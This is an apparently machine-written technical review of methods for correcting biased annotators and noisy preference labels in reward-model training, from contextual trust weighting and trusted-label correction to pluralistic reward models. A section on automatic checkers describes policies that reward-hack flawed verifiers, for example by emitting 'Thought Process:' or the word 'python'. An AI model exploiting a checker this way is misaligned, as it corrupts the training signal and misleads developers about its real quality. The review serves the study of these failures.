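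Annotators may change their behaviour once they know the system checks them. The researchers prove that such an annotator can have a bias of at most 2σ without losing influence, where σ is the reference signal's average error. An annotator with a bias of size b is at least b − σ away from the signal, while a truthful annotator is about σ away. The biased annotator keeps up with the truthful ones only if b − σ ≤ σ, which means b ≤ 2σ.

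In a simulation where annotators adjusted their bias to regain influence, the bias fell almost to zero. In another, bias spread among annotators through a social network, and ESA shifted its weight to the few who remained truthful.

However, the proof limits bias only on actions that the reference signal covers. An annotator who is accurate on checkable items and biased on all others passes the filter with full weight, even without trying to game it. For example, someone may know that rice can contain toxins and still prefer answers that flatter a user's short story. Food-safety guidance can expose mistakes about rice, but no such guidance exists for short stories.

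Removing annotators who fail a factual check can strengthen this kind of bias, just as removing careless annotators can. Suppose six of ten annotators know the facts but reward flattery of a user's writing, two know the facts and judge writing honestly, and two judge writing honestly but often get facts wrong. The check removes the last two, so the share of the weight held by annotators who reward flattery rises from 60% to 75% on questions about writing.

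Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) address this weakness of ESA, their earlier method, in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*. They argue that bias usually depends on context, and that a single trust score cannot describe an annotator who is honest about arithmetic but agrees with the user about politics. They call such annotators "Jekyll & Hyde" evaluators.

### Why votes alone can't identify the honest minority

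The follow-up also claims that no method can recover the truth from feedback alone when biased annotators form a majority in some context. It argues that the symmetry that makes Dawid–Skene fail affects every method. The votes could be the same if the honest minority and the biased majority swapped roles, so a method that uses only the votes does badly in at least one of the two cases, however much data it collects.

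The idea is sound, but Ghasemi and Crowley's proof doesn't establish it. Their biased annotators report the same scores in both worlds, and in the second world those scores are correct. The votes are therefore split in the first world and unanimous in the second, so a learner could easily tell the two worlds apart.

The argument holds if, instead, 40% of annotators favour answer A, 40% favour B, and the remaining 20% score at random. Either of the larger groups could be the honest one, and the votes would be the same. Honest annotators are a minority in both cases.

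Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) made a similar argument a decade earlier in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, about crowd workers who rate the quality of items. When fewer than half of the raters are reliable, dishonest raters can behave exactly like reliable raters with different favourites. Only ratings from an already trusted source can tell the two groups apart. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) generalises this to other learning problems in which most of the data may be bad. The learner can use the untrusted data to produce a short list of possible answers, then use a small verified set to choose among them.

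### How few checks can be enough

ESA ignores agreement between annotators, but agreement is still useful when most of them are biased. Reliable annotators should agree with one another, so Steinhardt and colleagues first look for large groups with similar ratings. If at least 20% of annotators are reliable, at most five separate groups can be that large. The manager rates a few random items, finds the group that agrees best with those ratings, and uses that group's judgements for the remaining items.

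The number of items the manager has to rate doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. It depends mainly on 1/(βε²), where β is the share of items to select and ε is the acceptable loss of quality. Selecting the best 10% with a loss of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes about 1,000 ratings from the manager, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The raters have to do far more for the guarantee to hold. The number of ratings each one gives scales with 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the share of raters who are reliable. With α = 0.2 and the same β and ε, that is 12.5 million ratings per person, which is impractical. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this number is likely not optimal.

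Steinhardt and colleagues have the manager rate items only after everyone else has finished, so dishonest raters can't know which items to be careful about. This would stop annotators from behaving well only on checked items, provided the manager can judge every kind of item. They also point out that test questions with known answers don't suit open-ended tasks such as translating a paragraph, where several answers may be equally good. Many prompts in a preference dataset are open-ended in the same way.

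A developer needs fewer expert checks if the items to check are chosen carefully. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2021) use the size of the majority to choose them. If up to 80% of workers are dishonest and the rest never err, a majority larger than 80% must include an honest worker and is therefore correct. The trusted expert checks only items with smaller majorities, and the system then removes every worker who got a checked item wrong, so dishonest workers must label correctly or risk removal.

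Zeng and Shen prove that the number of expert checks stays constant as the dataset grows, even when 80% of workers are dishonest, and that a version of the method works with pairwise comparisons. But the result allows reliable workers to make mistakes only if their error rate on every item is below one sixteenth of the fraction of workers who are reliable. When 20% of workers are reliable, the limit is 1.25%, and annotators of preference data make far more mistakes than that.

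### Trust that depends on the prompt

To deal with annotators who are honest only in some contexts, Ghasemi and Crowley replace ESA's single weight with a formula for each annotator:

trust in annotator m on context x = σ(θₘ · x)

Here x is a list of numerical features describing the context, and σ is the logistic function. After each check, the system adjusts θₘ according to whether annotator m's score was close to the reference signal. Between checks, it estimates the value of each action from all annotators' scores, weighted by trust.

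They prove that this method's regret grows more slowly than time, apart from a term for the small biases it tolerates. The part of the bound that depends on checks is proportional to 1/√p, where p is the probability of a check, so checking a quarter as often doubles it. It also grows with the complexity of the boundary between the contexts where an annotator is honest and those where they are biased.

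In this analysis, trusting a biased annotator is worse than excluding an honest one, because the bias leaves a permanent error in the estimates, while the exclusion only means that the learner needs more data.

The test used ten simulated annotators, 20 context features and five actions. Two annotators were honest, three told the truth in half of the contexts and reversed the rewards in the other half, and five gave every action a score close to 1. The method's regret levelled off, while the regret of learners that used the average or the median kept growing. The method learned to place intermediate trust in the three annotators who were honest in half of the contexts, and this trust changed with the context. It could not learn whom to trust when fewer than 1% of rounds were checked, and checking more than about 5% brought little further benefit.

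This setup is milder than the 80% adversarial majority Ghasemi and Crowley describe, because annotators who give every action the same score don't affect which action has the highest average. When the three contextual liars are truthful, five annotators support the right ranking and none oppose it; when they lie, two support it and three oppose it. Averaging should therefore get about half of the contexts right.

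The median did worse than the average, which the paper presents as confirmation of its impossibility theorem. A simpler explanation is that when five of ten scores are always close to 1, the median carries very little information about the action.

Ghasemi and Crowley also compare their method with a learner that ignores the annotators and trains only on the checks. This is the most important baseline, because it would show whether filtered feedback adds anything to the reference signal, but they give no result for it in the text. The feedback probably does help, because 5,000 rounds with a 5% check rate yield only about 250 yes-or-no answers, which is little data for estimating 100 parameters (20 features for each of five actions). They note that their annotators are synthetic and that nobody knows whether the method would work with real ones.

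### Bias on a hidden slice of prompts

All of these methods need checks where annotators are biased, but a developer may not know where that is. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies how much data a learner needs to choose correctly on the small, unknown fraction of prompts where feedback is biased.

The argument compares two possible worlds that differ only on the slice, where the best answer in one is the worst in the other. On all other prompts, the feedback is the same in both worlds and reveals nothing about which is real. On the slice, annotators favour one answer with probability ½ + b in one world and ½ − b in the other. Let s be the slice's share of prompts, n the number of comparisons, and G the overall loss from acting as if the wrong world were real. In at least one of the worlds, any learner's expected loss satisfies

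loss ≥ (G/4) · exp(−n · s · k), where k = 4b · artanh(2b), or roughly 8b²

Each comparison on the slice provides at most k units of evidence (measured as KL divergence) about which world is real, and only a share s of the comparisons fall on the slice.

With a slice of 1% (s = 0.01) and votes that split 55 to 45 (b = 0.05), the guaranteed loss is 20% of G after 1,000 comparisons, because only about ten of them concern the slice. It falls to 3% after 10,000 comparisons and almost to zero after 50,000. Rare, slight differences therefore take many comparisons to detect, but the number needed grows in proportion to 1/(s · b²), not exponentially. Gaikwad claims in the abstract that a learner needs exponentially many samples, but in the theorem, the lower bound on the loss shrinks exponentially as samples accumulate.

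Gaikwad also proves that a learner can solve the problem with a "calibration oracle", which identifies the prompts on the slice. This bound also grows in proportion to 1/(s · b²), because it includes every prompt the learner draws while waiting for one on the slice. The oracle saves money when the developer pays only for labels. In the same example, reducing the loss to 1% of G takes about 92,000 random prompts, but the developer needs labels for only about 920 of them.

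Knowing where the slice is may not be enough. Gaikwad defines the biased annotators as slightly favouring the worse answer, so a learner can use their labels to find the better answer only if it also knows that the labels there are reversed. Otherwise, more labels don't help, and the problem is harder than the theorem suggests. An outside check on even a few of these prompts would show that the labels are reversed.

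The theorem also assumes that prompts arrive independently, that the slice and the size of the bias stay fixed, and that other prompts carry no information about the slice. The last assumption is doubtful for a reward model, which scores answers partly by how similar they are to other answers. Correct labels on similar prompts might make its scores on the slice more accurate, but it might equally learn a shared preference for reassuring answers from the slice and apply it to other prompts.

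### From simulated scores to preference labels

In the ESA experiments, simulated annotators scored every action directly, and the researchers wrote the reference signals by hand, which they consider the method's main limitation. None of the experiments trained a language model or a reward model on preference labels. To apply the method to RLHF, a developer could multiply each label's loss by the annotator's weight. The reward model would then extend the trusted annotators' preferences, and any bias they share, to prompts that nobody had checked.

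Filtering would also take more checks on most preference datasets than in the simulations. All ten simulated annotators scored every action, so one check tested all of them. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so each check tests one annotator. If a mismatch with the reference signal counts as a distance of 1, a margin of 0.2 could mean that truthful annotators match it 90% of the time and biased ones 70%. Under the earlier bound, each annotator would then need about 60 checks, and would have to label roughly 600 pairs if the developer checks one in ten.

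This comes to 13,620 checks for the 227 annotators of MultiPref. Four people label each pair, so a developer would need reference labels for at least 3,405 pairs.

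## Training with a small set of trusted labels

Epistemic Source Alignment uses reference labels to determine which annotators to trust, so it only works if the dataset records who gave each label. Many preference datasets don't. With those datasets, developers can still use a trusted set, a small collection of labels they assume to be correct, to find where the other labels tend to be wrong.

### An error rate for every item

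In October 2026, several of the researchers behind SelectiveRM described a way to do this in *CleanRM*. Their method takes ratings of single answers and reduces each one to 1 (good) or 0 (bad). Every item, meaning a prompt with one answer, has two error rates of its own:

μ = chance that the recorded label is 0 when the true label is 1

ν = chance that the recorded label is 1 when the true label is 0

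Two error rates are useful because one kind of error is often more common than the other. For example, annotators might often approve a false but reassuring answer about rice and rarely reject a true one.

If a developer knew both rates, a simple formula would undo the errors on average:

recovered label = (recorded label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. Neither value is a possible label, but their average equals the true label. The average is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 for truly good answers and 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0 for truly bad ones.

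In practice nobody knows the rates, so CleanRM trains a small neural network to estimate them from the text of each item. Training repeats three steps:

1. The network predicts μ and ν for each noisy item, and the formula turns the recorded label into a recovered one.
2. Optimal transport, the matching technique that SelectiveRM also uses, finds the cheapest way to match the noisy items to the trusted ones.
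3. Training adjusts the network so that the matching becomes cheaper.

The cost of matching noisy item i to trusted item j has the same form as in SelectiveRM, but compares the recovered label with a trusted one:

C(i, j) = ℓ(recovered label of i, trusted label of j) + ‖z(i) − z(j)‖²

where z is again a numerical representation of the text.

The reward model then trains on the noisy labels with a corrected loss. Writing ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) for the ordinary loss when the label is 1 or 0, the corrected versions are

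ℓ*(1) = [(1 − ν) ℓ(1) − μ ℓ(0)] / (1 − μ − ν)

ℓ*(0) = [(1 − μ) ℓ(0) − ν ℓ(1)] / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ and ν both equal ε on every item, this is the unbiased loss for a single flip rate. In general, the corrected loss is unbiased when μ and ν are the true rates and μ + ν is below 1 for every item.

The second condition means that a good label is more likely for a truly good answer than for a truly bad one. A strong majority bias breaks it. If annotators approve 70% of the reassuring false answers and only 30% of the true ones, both error rates are 0.7 and add up to 1.4. The algebra would still work, because the denominator becomes negative and the formula reverses the labels. A trusted set could justify this reversal, but the theory behind CleanRM assumes that the estimated rates always add up to less than 1.

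The paper also proves that the estimated rates approach the true ones, but only by assuming that every item has close neighbours of both true labels, and that the recovered labels already match the trusted ones within each neighbourhood. The proof uses these assumptions to separate ν from μ, because different pairs of rates can explain the same labels. For example, if 40% of the noisy labels on some kind of answer are good, compared with 10% of the trusted labels, the difference could come from a ν of 0.33 and a μ of 0, or from a ν of 0.34 and a μ of 0.1.

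The proof also uses the average recorded label for an item, whereas the training procedure has only one label per item. The recovered value of a single label is never strictly between 0 and 1, so under squared error, the labels match best when every estimated error rate is zero. CleanRM rescales the squared errors within each batch, which may change this. The experiments suggest that the network learns something useful, though the theory doesn't fully explain why.

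### How CleanRM compares with earlier methods

The researchers tested CleanRM on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They kept 5% of the training labels as the trusted set and added errors to the rest. To make the chance of an error vary from item to item, they trained a reward model on the original labels and used its predictions to set the probability of flipping each label. They added errors to the validation data in the same way and left the test data unchanged.

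Their comparison covers 20 earlier methods, mostly from research on image classification. Eight of them also use the trusted set. Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021) introduced FasTEN in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*. FasTEN trains one classifier on the noisy labels, then averages its predictions over the trusted items of each class. If the classifier gives trusted pictures of cats an average 10% probability of being dogs, FasTEN estimates that annotators label cats as dogs 10% of the time. It applies this rate to every picture of a cat, however clear or blurred.

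*TrainRef*, by Ma, Liu and colleagues, uses trusted examples to find items in the noisy data whose labels look correct. It then combines the labels of similar items to revise each doubtful label, and the result can be a mixture, such as 70% one class and 30% another. The method can work with a single trusted example per class.

The table shows each reward model's R² on the test labels.

| Method | Uses trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
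|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| FasTEN | Yes | 0.119 | 0.437 | 0.733 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM, one global error rate | Yes | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The negative value means standard training on HelpSteer did worse than always predicting the average label. CleanRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, though its lead on UltraFeedback was small.

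Access to trusted labels alone made little difference to scores. On HelpSteer, seven of the eight earlier methods that used them scored below SelectiveRM, which used none. The eight averaged 0.16, and the twelve methods without trusted labels averaged 0.17. On the other two datasets, the methods with trusted labels averaged only about 0.01 higher.

How a method uses the reference therefore matters a great deal. FasTEN uses its trusted labels to estimate one error rate per class, which is the wrong quantity when errors vary from item to item. In CleanRM's own results, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100 with a single error rate for the whole dataset, though that version also forced μ and ν to be equal, which may account for part of the drop. With item-by-item rates but an older correction in place of the corrected loss, R² was 0.232.

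The comparison lacks an important baseline, a reward model trained only on the trusted labels. HelpSteer has about 37,000 items, so the trusted 5% contains roughly 1,800. All the methods start from a language model already trained as a reward model, and 1,800 correct labels might be enough to adapt it fairly well. Without this baseline, it is hard to say how much the noisy 95% of the data contributed.

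The trusted set could be even smaller. On UltraFeedback, performance levelled off once about 3% of the data was trusted. With 1% trusted and an average flip rate of 20%, R² was still above 0.47, about as good as TrainRef in the main comparison. Using a larger language model did not make up for leaving the labels uncorrected. On PKU-SafeRLHF, standard training with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.673, while CleanRM reached 0.776 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

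The researchers then trained two policies against the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models for 20 steps. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, decided whether their answers to three sets of adversarial prompts were safe. These are the shares it judged safe:

| Reward model | Qwen3-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN | Llama-3.1-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.5% | 28.7% | 59.5% | 52.2% | 39.9% | 46.3% |
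| SelectiveRM | 72.7% | 43.2% | 66.1% | 64.8% | 54.4% | 53.1% |
| FasTEN | 68.9% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 61.1% | 43.2% | 50.0% |
| TrainRef | 74.9% | 44.3% | 67.8% | 66.7% | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| CleanRM | 79.4% | 51.5% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 58.2% | 57.5% |

The methods improve on standard training by 11 to 23 percentage points and rank in almost the same order as in the reward-model test. However, the prompts are all attempts to get harmful output, and the judge counts every refusal as safe. A policy that refused everything would score 100%, so the test doesn't measure whether the safer policies were still helpful.

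### What "clean" means in this test

The trusted labels in these experiments are the datasets' original labels, which in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4. If the original annotators shared a bias, the trusted 5% and the test labels contain it too, and a reward model that reproduces it gets a better score. The experiments therefore show that CleanRM can recover from errors the researchers added, but they don't test whether it can recover from errors already in the original labels.

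Those errors may be common. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared several open preference datasets with a separate reward model's scores and found that the ratings in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer often disagreed with them. The reward model may have been wrong in some cases, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that either dataset's ratings are correct.

The simulated errors also suit CleanRM because they depend on a reward model's predictions, and CleanRM's network estimates error rates from similar text features. As with the flip-aware loss, real errors may follow a pattern that those features capture poorly.

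To correct a majority bias, a developer would need trusted labels from people who don't share it. The CleanRM paper suggests expert audits or repeated annotation as practical sources. An expert in food safety could supply the right label for the rice prompt. Repeated annotation would remove careless mistakes but carry a majority's bias into the trusted set. For now, CleanRM handles only ratings of single answers and leaves comparisons between answers to future work.

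### Checking millions of pairs

A trusted set can also help a developer clean a large dataset before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. It first built a trusted set of "gold" labels. Fewer than 20 annotators followed a protocol that required them to look up factual claims with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each.

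The first stage of the cleaning went through eight rounds:

1. The team trained a reward model on labels from AI judges and tested it on the gold labels.
2. For each gold pair, the system retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked data. It retrieved eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong, and fewer the more confidently the model got it right.
3. AI judges labelled the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar gold examples in their instructions.

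The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. The team trained another reward model on the gold labels alone. One of the filters kept a pair only if its original label agreed with this gold model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the resulting data averaged 85.8% on seven public tests, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding pairs from the discarded data with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6%. The improvement was largest on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. The final model got 93.5% of these right, while no earlier model in the comparison exceeded 63% and several did worse than guessing. Since annotators often prefer attractive formatting, this is some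 of the best evidence that checked labels can reduce a bias that annotators share.

Later work has continued to use the model as a point of comparison. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) still listed it as the best on RM-Bench, though most of the other models in that comparison were older.

### Which part of the checking helped

In an early version of the project, a reward model trained with an additional 12 million unchecked pairs did no better than one trained on the small starting set alone. Having AI judges filter the data without gold examples raised the average score by only 0.1 points in the first round.

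Human labels helped more, but mainly when the annotators could check the facts. The team compared three ways of working, starting from the same reward model:

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI models and the full protocol | 74.2 |

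The first row of human labels is the usual form of preference data. Its gain of 0.4 points may be chance, because the three groups of pairs in this experiment gave scores up to 0.6 points apart before the annotators worked on them. Most of the improvement came with the tools and the protocol.

The team also relabelled the gold pairs in other ways. On questions with an objective answer, people without AI tools agreed with the gold labels 81% of the time, a 19% error rate if the gold labels are right. AI judges agreed 75% of the time on their own and 93% when given similar gold examples. The 93% figure is probably too high, because the gold annotators could consult some of the same AI models that later served as judges, so the gold labels and the judges may share mistakes.

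Agreement between reward models was a poor guide for the large-scale filter. The team sampled pairs that each filter kept or reversed and asked people whether they agreed with the filter's decision.

| Filter | Agreed with kept labels | Agreed with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier reward models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Gold model alone | 84% | 88% |
| Gold model and best first-stage model | 86% | 92% |

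Combining the two earlier models was no better than using the stronger one alone (72% and 61%). Both models came from the same project and had probably learned similar mistakes. If people disagree with 40% of a filter's reversals, the filter is spoiling many correct labels. The gold model did much better because its training labels had been checked externally.

The gap widened over the eight rounds. By the last round of the early version, reward models trained on the human-guided data scored 79.0, or 83.0 with corrected labels added. Those trained on data from the same process without human guidance scored about 74.5, and those trained on the unfiltered data scored 72.2. The team could not afford to run the strongest AI models of 2025 at this scale, and newer AI judges might need less human guidance.

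The new 8-billion-parameter reward model also produced better policies. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat tests after training against it, compared with 34.4 after training against the team's older 27-billion-parameter reward model.

The protocol has a drawback for questions of taste. It specified what a good answer should contain, which the team acknowledges may miss minority preferences. Annotators also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The reward models' scores are therefore most informative about questions with a clear answer.

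### Letting a program supply the label

For some prompts, a program can replace the annotator, which keeps annotators' tastes and misconceptions out of the labels. The program can compare a mathematical answer with an answer key, run code against tests, or check a formal proof line by line. *CodeScaler* (2026) trains a reward model for code this way, using solutions that pass every test as preferred answers and solutions that fail any test as rejected ones.

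The Skywork data gives a rough idea of what share of prompts such checks could cover. About 33% of its prompts concern code and 7.5% mathematics. Another 40% are requests for information, where a search can often verify the facts but a simple program usually can't. Advice makes up 11% and creative writing 4%. These shares describe public datasets, most of which contain AI-written text, and real users may ask for other things.

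Even on a suitable prompt, a check can rank two answers only if one passes and the other fails. If a policy is right 80% of the time and its answers are independent, that happens for 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. When both answers are right, a judge still has to decide which explanation is clearer.

Automatic checks also make mistakes. Developers mostly use them directly as the reward, without a reward model, so the best evidence comes from that setting. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that different checks fail in different directions:

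| Check | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare answers with a key | Reject correct answers | Accept 86–93% of correct mathematical answers, but only 35–58% in general science |
| Tests that run code | Accept wrong programs | A known-wrong fix passed on 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark |
| AI judges | Usually accept wrong answers | Accepted 34% of wrong answers on a mathematics test |
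| Formal proof checkers | Accept a valid proof of the wrong statement | Audits found statements that didn't express the intended problem |

The answer keys also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a popular coding test, have wrong reference solutions. Adding more AI judges helps less than their number suggests, because their errors overlap. Nine leading judges together were worth about two independent votes.

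False rejections can produce labels that prefer one correct answer over another. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, and the policy is again right 80% of the time. When one answer is right and the other wrong, the checker almost never reverses them, because it would have to misjudge both. But when both are right, it accepts one and rejects the other 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Because the policy is usually right, such pairs make up about 29% of the resulting labels. If the checker rejects answers because of their format, a reward model trained on these labels will learn to score the accepted format higher. This is mostly harmless if the checker accepts "0.5" but not "1/2", and less so if it rejects answers for their length or tone.

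### Errors that a policy can find

The review's main conclusion resembles the earlier finding about preference labels, that the pattern of the errors matters more than their rate. If a check errs at random, the policy's learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

This is the same quantity as CleanRM's 1 − μ − ν. In one experiment in the review, a policy trained with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with no rewards reversed. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed.

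Errors that the policy can trigger are much more dangerous. In another experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a policy trained against an AI judge that stock openings could fool, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A reward model trained on such a judge's labels could learn the same weakness, because the errors follow a simple rule.

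A checker's average error rate before training can therefore be misleading. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared a checker that accepted numbers slightly too high or too low with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The second accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more damage, because it pushed the policy steadily towards overestimates or underestimates. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also warns against judging a checker by a single measure, because it found that an AI judge of code could recognise most correct programs and still provide poor rewards.

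A check that works well at first can also get worse as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A developer who relies on such a judge needs to retest it on the policy's latest answers, using labels from another source.

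## Keeping minority preferences instead of filtering them out

Trusted labels and automatic checks help when one answer is better and some annotators missed that. They can't show whether accurate advice about the rice should be blunt or gentle, because annotators who disagree about that have different preferences, and none of them are wrong. Filtering out the minority's labels would discard correct information about what those people want.

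### Why one score can't suit everyone

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer blunt advice and choose it 90% of the time, while the other 20% prefer gentle advice and choose that 90% of the time. A reward model trained only on the larger group would score the blunt answer 2.20 points higher than the gentle one, and a model trained only on the smaller group would score it 2.20 points lower. In the pooled data, the blunt answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the labels, so a single reward model scores it 1.05 points higher. This understates the majority's preference and reverses the minority's. At τ = 0.1, a policy that starts out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving the gentle one about once in 35,000 times.

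When two groups rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, any single score ranks the pair wrongly for at least one group, and more data would not fix this. If 26% of people prefer a gentle answer and the rest prefer a blunt one, preference matching would give the gentle answer 26% of the time. But it would give it to people at random, so most of those who want the gentle answer would still get the blunt one.

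Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model fits a group worse when the group's preferences are unusual or when it supplies few of the labels. They also measured this effect, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes. The table shows how often the model agreed with each group as the larger group's share of annotators grew.

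| Ratio of annotators | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The two groups must agree on many pairs, since a single score fitted both fairly well when the groups were the same size. But when one group was only twice as large as the other, accuracy for the smaller group fell to about chance.

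### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked for mismatches between seven public reward models and the opinions of real demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a set of survey questions. Elle converted the scores into percentages, with each answer's share proportional to exp(score), and compared them with the groups' own answers. Alignment is 1 when the two distributions are identical.

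The reward models' alignment with all respondents to the PRISM survey ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 and depended more on the model than on the demographic group. However, the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models across 60 groups in American opinion surveys. The models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best. Describing the target group in the prompt had little effect, and most models matched the group better without the description.

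The shared ranking may not reflect shared opinions. A reward model whose scores are close together gives every answer a similar percentage, so it will most resemble the groups whose opinions are most evenly divided. Elle also collected most of the data in late 2024 and did not trace the differences to each model's annotators. Li, Fang and colleagues suggest in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* that uneven recruitment of annotators may contribute to disparities between groups.

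### A reward for each group

The obvious alternative is to train several reward models. Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups from the labels themselves:

1. Start with a chosen number of reward models.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives their labels the highest probability.
3. Retrain each reward model on the labels of its own annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

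The method needs several labels from each person and a record of who gave each one, but no demographic information. In the test, it sorted all the simulated annotators correctly after four rounds. Real people would be harder to sort, because the simulated annotators were GPT-4 following written descriptions of each group's taste.

Separate rewards don't determine what the policy should do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes three aims: presenting several reasonable views in one answer, adapting to a specified group, and matching the spread of opinion in a population. MaxMin-RLHF has a different aim, which is to train one policy for everyone that serves the worst-off group as well as possible:

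maximise over π: the smallest, over groups u, of [average of r_u(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)]

In practice, training repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on three pairs of groups, using GPT-4 to judge how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. Each cell gives the win rate by group A's preferences, then by group B's. Group A is the larger group where the ratio is 10:1.

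| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, annotators 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| One reward, annotators 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

Group A lost little, since even the best single-reward policy for that group beat MaxMin-RLHF by only about one point. But the test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. MaxMin-RLHF's reward models also seem to have been trained on feedback from equal numbers of annotators, which makes the middle row the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, group B gained between two and eight points.

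Keeping minority preferences can take little away from the majority when the two groups care about different things, as in an earlier test with GPT-2. Most annotators wanted positive film reviews and didn't care about length, while a fifth wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This kind of compromise isn't possible when one group wants exactly what the other dislikes.

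### Groups with few labels

Each group also has to supply enough labels to train its own reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review test and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority much worse when the minority supplied less than about 20% of the data. A reward model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so a model trained on one group's 100 labels is expected to have about ten times the error of a model trained on all 10,000.

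SharedRep-RLHF reduces this problem by assuming that groups care about many of the same things in different proportions. The parameters of group u's reward model are

θ_u = B · w_u

where B describes a set of shared traits, such as brevity or correctness, and w_u is the weight that group u gives to each. Everyone's labels help to learn B, so a small group's labels only have to determine its weights. The method assumes that the developer already knows which group each annotator belongs to, though the sorting procedure from MaxMin-RLHF could supply this.

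Mukherjee and colleagues state that every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This can't hold for arbitrarily small groups, because only a group's own labels carry information about its weights, and a group with no labels could have any weights.

They tested the method on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, the majority mainly wanted short solutions, the minority mainly wanted guiding questions, and both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

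| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing traits helped most when the minority was very small. On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, presumably because the minority then had enough labels to train its own reward model. The comparison includes only the minority's scores, so it doesn't show how the majority's scores were affected.

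Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, propose a simpler method called preference-aware RLHF. It clusters annotators by the length and average text features of the answers they chose, then trains a separate reward model for each cluster. The researchers simulated 60 annotators, split equally between those who liked concise, detailed and technical answers. The clusters matched these groups only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

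| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
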